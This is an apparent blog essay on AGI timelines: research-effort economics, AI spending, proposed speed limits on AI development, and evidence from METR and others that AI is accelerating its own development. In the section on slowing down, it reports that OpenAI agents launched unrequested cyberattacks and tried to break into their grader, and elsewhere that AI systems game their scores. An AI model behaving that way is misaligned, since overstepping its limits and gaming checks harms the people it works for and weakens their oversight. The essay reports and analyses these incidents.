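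Events since then haven't proved them wrong. AGI in the strict sense hasn't arrived, and developers have changed their methods as well as scaling them, so nobody has tested scaling alone. Some related opinions now look mistaken, however. In the same survey, 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Language models have since reached that level in mathematics mainly by learning, though they also use symbolic proof checkers.

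According to The Decoder, the abilities the report found missing in 2025 included long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for past events, causal reasoning and a grasp of physical reality. Agents now carry out software projects that last for days, and Astra can work out cause and effect in a small game. Systems still lack continual learning and a grasp of physical reality. A researcher who gave the survey's answer today could reasonably give fewer reasons for it.

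### One problem or several?

Better learning from little data would fix many of these weaknesses. An AI editor that needed only ten corrections to learn a host's taste could probably keep the job. A robot that could learn a task in about 20 hours of practice, as a teenager learns to drive, wouldn't need millions of hours of demonstrations. Learning from less data might even help with Ord's problem. History offers perhaps a few dozen examples of people founding new fields of mathematics, which is far too few for present training methods but might be enough for a system that learned a great deal from each one. Sutskever and Sutton both seem to be describing this kind of learning, though they would build it differently.

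On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned new games with fewer actions than people needed, yet its training used thousands of times more data than a person takes in during childhood. "Sample efficiency" therefore covers two separate abilities. One is learning within a task, by reading and reasoning while the parameters stay fixed, and the best models are now very good at it. The other is learning that permanently changes the network, which is still slow and tends to damage what the network had already learned.

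If only one idea is missing, the best guess may be an efficient way to turn what a model has worked out during a task into lasting changes in its parameters. *Learning, Fast and Slow* provides a little support for this. The same method improved learning speed, reduced forgetting and made the next task easier, as you would expect if the three problems had a common cause.

Henry Molaison kept his intelligence after he lost most of his ability to form new memories. This suggests that, at least in people, reasoning well and storing the results depend on different parts of the brain.

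Asking good questions seems to be an even more separate problem. A system that learns more from each piece of feedback still needs feedback, and how long that takes to arrive depends on the work. An editor gets a verdict the same afternoon, but mathematicians may wait decades to find out whether a new field was worth opening. Faster learning would therefore help more with ordinary jobs than with the most original research.

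Those jobs may not require a new idea. If notes, summaries and longer inputs keep improving, an agent with frozen parameters might become a good editor, and lasting changes to the network would just be a more efficient way of doing the same thing. A developer could test this by giving an agent one real job for six months, counting how often it repeats a mistake that somebody has already corrected, and comparing that count with a new employee's in the same job.

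## How much would more money and effort shorten the wait?

Goertzel said AGI could arrive within ten years if people really tried. Whether that is plausible depends on how much faster research goes with more money and work, which economists often describe with a single number.

### What extra effort buys

That number is the parallelisation exponent, λ. Research speed is assumed to be proportional to effort raised to the power λ. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the speed. λ is usually lower because researchers repeat each other's work and some steps can't start until others have finished.

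To reach a fixed goal in half the time, research has to go twice as fast, so effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/λ). That is 4 if λ is 0.5 and about 10 if λ is 0.3. The total bill rises too, since four times the effort for half as long costs twice as much. The last column below shows the extra effort it would take to reach in 10 years a goal that is 25 years away at today's effort:

| λ | Effort needed to halve the time | Effect on the total bill | Effort needed to cut 25 years to 10 |
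|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100 times | 50 times | 450 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 5 times | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 3.2 times | 1.6 times | 4.6 times |

For AI research, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6, and other models of AI progress have used values from about 0.4 to 0.7. The paper gives equal weight to researchers' thinking and the computing power they need for experiments. A company that doubled both would make progress about 50% faster. A company that doubled only its researchers would have an effective exponent of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and would make progress 23% faster. The paper's range for this effective exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, so halving the time by hiring alone might take anywhere from three to a hundred times as many researchers.

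Extra computing power on its own seems to help even less. The same paper cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies that speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.22, so doubling the speed with compute alone would take about 23 times as much, if the same relationship holds when compute increases.

All these figures are partly guesswork. As *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out, the available measures of AI research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, also doubts that any single exponent can hold at every scale. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines a factory owner who wants to double the factory's productivity. However many engineers the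 owner hires, productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because the engineers have to think of changes, make them and test them, probably several times over. A field can therefore use only so much effort at any moment, and past that limit more money does nothing until somebody invents better ways to divide up the work.

Trammell suggests measuring this directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

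### Looking for an idea nobody has had

More money and effort help most when people already know what has to be done. A company that wants a data centre sooner can put separate crews on the foundations, the cooling and the power supply. Nobody can list the tasks needed to find a missing idea, and the discovery may also depend on something else happening first. For example, rewarding language models for good reasoning would have achieved little in 2016, whatever the budget, because the models of the time were too weak to produce any.

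The AGI-09 respondents seem to have had this kind of problem in mind when they estimated that enormous sums would bring AGI only a few years sooner. Suppose the world was then spending $100 million a year on AGI, and "a few years" means that a 31-year wait became 26. The implied λ is about 0.03 for respondents who read the survey's figure as $100 billion, and about 0.08 for those who saw the misprint of $1 billion. Both are far below the values modellers use now.

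Even when nobody knows the answer, extra teams can usefully look in different places. Suppose exactly one of ten possible approaches works, and a project with the whole budget needs three years to test each approach. If λ is 0.5, a team with a tenth of the budget works at about a third of the speed and needs nine and a half years.

In nine and a half years, the big project can test three approaches, which gives it a 30% chance of success. Ten small teams, each with its own approach, are certain to succeed in the same time. But if everyone knew which approach was right, the big project would finish in three years, and splitting the money would delay success by more than six years. Small teams do even better in this example if λ is lower, because a smaller budget then slows a team down less.

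The example assumes that the teams choose different approaches. Trammell suspects that quantum mechanics would have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He was writing about identical copies of an AI model, but human researchers also follow fashions, and most now work on language models. The example also assumes that a small team can afford a fair test. Magic's run for about $500,000 suggests that it sometimes can, although a method that only works in very large models would look like a failure in a small test.

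### Past crash programmes

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual models for a determined effort. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that each cost about 0.4% of US national income (GDP) in its most expensive year. The campaign against cancer and the attempt to build a fusion power station are less encouraging:

| Programme | Peak share of US GDP | Aim | Result |
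|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | 0.4% | An atomic bomb | Success in three years |
| Apollo, from 1961 | 0.4% | People on the Moon by 1970 | Success in eight years |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | about 0.04% in the 1970s | Campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976 | Death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
| US magnetic fusion, 1976 plan | about 0.01% in the 1980s | A demonstration power plant by 1990, at the fastest pace | No plant yet |

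Engineers on Apollo had very hard problems, but they could already calculate from Newton's laws how much fuel it would take to reach the Moon. Doctors in 1971, by contrast, didn't know what made a cell cancerous. The government roughly tripled the National Cancer Institute's budget within five years, and some of the new money paid for basic biology. In 1976 researchers found that a cancer-causing gene in a virus was an altered copy of a normal gene. Imatinib, one of the first drugs designed to block the product of such a gene, reached patients in 2001. The money eventually paid for the missing ideas, but it took decades, and nobody could have scheduled them.

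The usual lesson, that money works when the science is known and fails when it isn't, is less secure than the table suggests, because the two disappointing programmes also had a tenth of the money or less. In 1976, fusion planners drew up several schedules and said that the lowest level of funding would never produce a power station. Congress has provided less than that for most of the time since. Supporters of fusion can therefore argue, as Goertzel does about AGI, that nobody really tried.

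Governments also commit huge sums to crash programmes when advisers tell them that a goal is within reach, so the successes partly show that the advisers were right. Even then, the Manhattan Project's leaders paid for several ways of making bomb material at the same time, and when one bomb design failed in 1944, they moved much of the laboratory to another.

As of 2026, an AI company can predict fairly well how much a bigger training run will lower a model's loss, much as Apollo's engineers could calculate how much fuel they needed. But nobody has a comparable formula for predicting when a model will be able to keep learning on the job, or how much it would cost to get there.

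### What the world spends on AI now

The world is already spending far more on AI than either of the successful programmes spent. In Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 interview *Dylan Patel*, Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated spending on AI data centres and equipment at a little over $1 trillion for 2026 and expected more than $2 trillion in 2028. The interview's introduction gives a total of over $10 trillion by the end of the decade. One trillion dollars is a little under 1% of the world's income. It is also about 3% of US GDP, compared with 0.4% for Apollo at its peak, although not all of the AI money is spent in the US.

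Most of this money pays for chips and the buildings that house them. Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy much of the equipment and rent part of it to AI developers. Dylan Patel said that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the two now pay for more of their growth from revenue. A megawatt of computing costs them about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a single megawatt.

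The trillion overstates the effort to reach AGI, because some of it pays for data centres that answer customers' questions rather than for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Only a small part of that $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest went largely on experiments.

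The hundred small teams that Goertzel wanted would have cost about $200 million a year, and OpenAI spent 25 times as much on research computing alone. Suppose he was right that those teams could have built AGI in ten years. With 25 times the effort, it should take two years if λ is 0.5, and just under four if λ is 0.3. OpenAI would then have finished between the end of 2025, which has already passed, and the end of 2027.

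There is also plenty of money for other approaches, even if most of this money is going into language models, which Goertzel doesn't think will be enough. Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025, when it had no product. That would have paid for all hundred teams for fifteen years. If the right approach is still short of funds, the most likely reason is that investors can't tell which one it is.

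### How far can spending grow?

Spending can't keep doubling every two years until 2036, though Dylan Patel expects roughly that pace up to 2028. Annual spending would reach $32 trillion, about a sixth of the world economy even if that grows by 5% a year. The world now invests only about a quarter of its income, counting investment of every kind. If spending rose to about $6 trillion by 2036, and research spending rose in proportion, research would go 2.4 times as fast as today with a λ of 0.5, or 1.7 times with a λ of 0.3. Cheaper chips would speed it up further.

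Physical limits could take effect earlier. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could probably do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and that electric power was the tightest constraint. That is 2,000 times the 10²⁶ operations that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. So it seems a single run could still be much larger, if a company thought it worth the money.

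**Power.** Nvidia's chief executive has said that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and equip. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 18 gigawatts of data centres, which would use as much power as 18 large nuclear reactors produce. The United States uses just under 500 gigawatts on average. Developers can build a data centre in a year or two, but connecting it to the grid can take much longer, and by 2025 gas turbine makers were quoting waits of several years.

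One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. A new chip factory takes several years to build and equip. A factory ordered in 2027 can therefore increase the supply of chips from about 2032 to 2036, but a sudden government programme in 2034 would mostly raise the price of existing chips.

**Data.** With the balance of model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text. Training on all of it three times would give about 900 trillion, which should be just enough even though repeated text is slightly less useful than new text. Another hundredfold increase in computation would need ten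 times as many tokens, and most of them would have to come from AI systems or from recordings of people at work.

Finance may be the least predictable limit. In late November 2026, the Bank of England called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to sell over $300 billion of bonds that year. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's chips. If customers buy less AI than expected, both companies lose at the same time.

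Investors have already become more nervous. The main index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Dwarkesh and Dylan Patel discussed whether so much corporate borrowing could raise interest rates for everyone and push some heavily indebted countries into default.

A crash in investment would probably delay AGI by less than people might expect. If extra effort brings small returns, losing some of it would add only a limited delay. Halving the effort would turn ten years of research into about fourteen if λ is 0.5, or about twelve if λ is 0.3. A real crash could cause a longer delay, because teams would break up and half-built data centres might stand empty.

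### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the people best placed to speed up AI now want to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to break into the program grading them. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety work.

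His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks instead for a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

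Anthropic, starting with itself, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If a company produced such a model every four months and did nothing useful while it waited, 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

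Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei defends the six-week delay as "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the race between companies, but six weeks hardly affects whether AGI arrives by 2036. Even a two-year delay would matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived shortly before then.

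Pachocki proposes that developers limit the models themselves by agreeing not to go below a certain pretraining loss, along with limits based on other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki wrote in a companion essay that no lab's safety methods were good enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

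Loss is awkward to cap. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does. Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would fix that, but Kaplan's objections are harder to deal with. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A cap would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce badly behaved models. Anthropic has evidence that faults in some of its training exercises contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply. The report also notes that a cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

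Ivanov concludes from his results on downloadable models that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming the leading commercial models behave similarly. His central estimate is that progress would run at 52% of its normal speed, so an advance that would have taken five years would take nearly ten.

Companies would also move people and computers from pretraining to work the cap didn't cover. If that doubled the effort on later stages of training, and λ is 0.5, progress would go at about 73% of its old speed instead of 52%, and the five years would become seven.

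Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would go further and pause progress in frontier algorithms until companies have improved their security and their control over their models. Mowshowitz summarises his case in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down, and he worries that if a company waits to pause until it has a very powerful model, someone may steal the model during the delay. A pause on algorithms would slow progress much more than a cap on loss, since better methods have produced most of the recent gains. It would also be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a new training method, which might be a page of notes.

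Agreement among the companies will be difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* argues. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, so most of these plans depend on governments.

Congress has not passed any of them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. By 4 December there were three proposals more ambitious than these, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what Amodei and Pachocki want, because it would let the government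 limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic has taken a less strict position in Washington than Amodei takes in his essays. A draft bill that it circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. US law also would not bind developers in China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but the two governments would have to go much further to agree on a limit to the speed of AI development.

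## Could AI systems do the remaining research themselves?

Amodei wants to slow AI down partly because AI has begun helping to build its successors. If AI can take over the rest of the research, the number of missing ideas will matter much less.

Suppose AGI needs six more ideas, and people find one every three years. Finding all six would take 18 years, and finding twelve would take 36. Now suppose AI does the research, and each idea makes it twice as fast at finding the next. The first idea still takes three years, but the second takes 18 months and the third takes nine, so all six arrive in just under six years. Finding twelve would take only about a month longer.

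This assumes that AI can find all of the ideas. If it can't find the fourth, everyone has to wait for a person to find it.

### When does self-improvement speed up?

Most models of recursive self-improvement hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. A simple version is

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of the software, or how much AI can do with a given amount of computing.
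- R is research effort.
- λ is the parallelisation exponent, which determines how much extra effort speeds up research.
- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

If AI does all the research, then software that is twice as good provides twice the research effort on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

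With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, each doubling of the software takes 0.87 (2^(−0.2)) times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, at which point the formula gives infinitely good software. No real process can reach that point, so some other limit would have to take over first. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

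The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 | 10.1 years |

Even in the bottom row, where progress keeps slowing, software improves a thousandfold in about ten years. If that is enough, AGI could arrive by 2036 without an intelligence explosion, though the Singularity is much harder to reach without one.

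Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, so they usually estimate *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. In this model *r* equals λ/β, which is 1.5 in the top row and 0.67 in the bottom row. Davidson explains that software progress accelerates after automation if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

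The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

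METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

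The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that including recent internal models raised it to 1.9. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

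Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check that finding for themselves. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

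The 80% figure calls for the most caution. The benchmark scores show that something sped up, but attributing the speedup to AI requires knowing how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, and METR's reasons for its answer are redacted. METR's reputation is some reason to trust that answer. It criticised the redactions publicly, even though companies could deny it access in future for doing so.

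### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much in three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more training compute. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
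2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, maybe 10.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in this assessment, compares the result to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup by hiring more people, no matter how many.

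Other measurements are lower but older. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output under standard economic models, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

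Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate. But a tenfold speed-up is possible only if people do no more than a tenth of the old work at the old speed. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" just over a quarter of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures could be right if Claude does most of the work on projects that people lead, or if researchers have changed what they work on. Otherwise a tenfold speed-up looks too high, and either METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration or labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

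### What the agents can do

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide when to scale up.

OpenAI followed up in November with success rates for its agents. They completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

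If agents did 46% of all research work instantly, and people did the remaining 54% at the same speed as before, research would go 1/0.54 or about 1.9 times as fast. But researchers presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, so 46% is too high for research work as a whole. Checking failed attempts also takes time. On the other hand, a failed attempt may still produce something useful, and people can run dozens of agents overnight.

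METR has also measured the time horizons of public models (how long a task they can complete) on work related to AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear criteria for success. The older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

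Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but did worse at those that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is directly relevant to self-improvement, because AI researchers spend much of their time deciding what to measure.

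The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave September's best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found on its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times what Google found (about 9 minutes).

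These horizons are for an 80% success rate, which is hard to reach when the work is messy. An agent can complete nearly half of all three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the short ones. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to score 80%. But when Naam compares the same models on both kinds of task, the gap is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

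### Why AI research might be easier than other work

Patel argues that AI research suits today's systems unusually well. They have become extremely good at mathematics, where a program can check their work, and Patel thinks AI research has plenty of similar checks. For instance, a researcher who changes the training method can measure the loss on text the model hasn't seen.

He even expects AI's present skills to matter more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as prove conjectures. AI companies mostly want models that are cheaper to train or perform better, and they will use a method that nobody understands to get them. A system that tries thousands of combinations of existing ideas and keeps whatever works could be very valuable to them.

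The next step is to get from narrow skill to general ability. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, although it still can't do most jobs. Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to make that much progress in one year. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so this would be about six times the average pace of those years. METR estimates a doubling for Anthropic.

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers, thinks he has left out the hardest part, which is turning vague goals into measures that an AI system can't cheat. She says this is most of the work of making AGI. To improve a score you first have to define one, and AI systems learn to raise their scores in ways nobody intended. A company that wants an AI with good editorial taste, for example, can't just tell its agents to maximise "taste".

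Patel replies that several measures already capture general ability, including loss, the number of open mathematical problems solved and how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that a good learning method tends to work far outside the area where people first tested it. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also works well for generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models now help with many other kinds of work.

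Wu also doubts that AI can simply automate the work on training data. Patel replies that in his own study of pretraining, better data mattered more than better model designs. The main improvements came from filtering text and generating new text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the text covers.

Each of them is right about a different stage. Loss was a good enough guide for building today's models, so agents could probably improve pretraining a great deal without inventing a new measure. But GPT-4.5 was less capable than o3 despite having a lower loss, and ARC-AGI-3, which took people a long time to design, lasted about six months before Astra nearly reached the maximum score. If measures become obsolete that quickly, somebody has to keep inventing better ones, and METR's test suggests that AI can't do that yet.

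### Experiments need computers

A million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. In the simple model, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, A. If effort instead depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, and that computing power is fixed, effort rises only with the square root of A. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, the growth rate becomes A^(0.3 − 0.4). Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the last, so progress slows instead of accelerating, and the ten doublings take seven years instead of three.

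But better methods can also reduce the compute that experiments need. Magic matched a leading model with a fiftieth of the training compute, and a company with that method could run fifty tests with the compute that one used to take. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as the software improved, the fixed supply of chips would support more and more research, and the original result would hold again. The outcome is probably somewhere in between, because companies also have to test ideas at the size of their largest models, and those runs aren't getting smaller.

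Fixed computing power also makes estimates of *r* too high. Part of the measured improvement in software comes from methods that work better in larger training runs, and an explosion driven by software alone would happen too fast for developers to buy many more chips. Davidson agrees, but expects the error to be small.

In Davidson's invented example, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. The formula for *r* uses a logarithmic scale, on which this is a drop of about a quarter. An *r* of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1 and still produce an explosion, but an *r* of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, and progress would fizzle out. Davidson reasonably calls the error small, but it could change the predicted outcome if the true value is close to 1. He asks AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

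### Did reinforcement learning just arrive late?

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it was getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got about a year earlier. That boost would have little to do with AI doing research, and it would eventually run out rather than compound.

Several measurements fit this explanation. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability have accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. In a forum comment, Matheus Popst points out that the Epoch index started rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. Popst suspects that companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point.

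The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow quickly while it is a small share of a company's training compute. If the share is 1%, the company can increase it fiftyfold by moving chips from other work. Once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it without buying more chips. For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, after time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year.

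METR's answer is only partly satisfying. It agrees that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but believes AI caused most of the rest and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. That doesn't quite rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, since a company can give reinforcement learning a larger share of its compute while the total grows at the usual rate. But METR has seen Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning, and nostalgebraist hasn't.

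Anthropic's progress in 2027 should help show which explanation is right. If reinforcement learning arrived late, progress should drop back towards its old pace as that method matures. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should stay fast or accelerate further, even if computing power doesn't grow any faster. METR's November update found no general slowdown on checkable tasks, which is some evidence that the boost isn't already running out, but a few more months of data will be much more useful.

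### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doesn't think this leads to an explosion. Naam estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A weak loop is like a microphone that picks up a tenth of the sound from its own loudspeaker. Each echo is fainter than the one before, so the sound gets a little louder but never builds to a shriek.

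His reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep up the current pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration as of September, six weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

If METR's result is correct, AI has already sped up progress at one company by about 70%, which is hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as Naam thinks. But even a doubling in speed wouldn't prove that the loop can sustain itself. AI could double the speed of research once, and researchers could then need the extra speed just to keep up with harder problems. To rule this out, we would need to know how much the next improvement in AI would add to research speed, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might help. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects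 to reach such an important threshold soon.

Naam is also writing about a much higher bar than AGI, and he still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology. The blog's host, introducing the essay, doubts that the argument matters much in practice, because AI will probably be far better than people at most or all things fairly soon, with or without an explosion. An explosion does matter to the Singularity, which is a claim about speed, but the host's point is fair for AGI by 2036.

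### Small improvements or new paradigms?

Automated research might turn out to be excellent at small improvements and poor at finding new approaches. In September, Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers to suppose that the world still had no superintelligence in 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel 2026). Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten answered that the present recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning may be far from the best possible learner. AI slightly better than every human researcher could then improve the recipe very quickly and still be held back by the recipe's limits.

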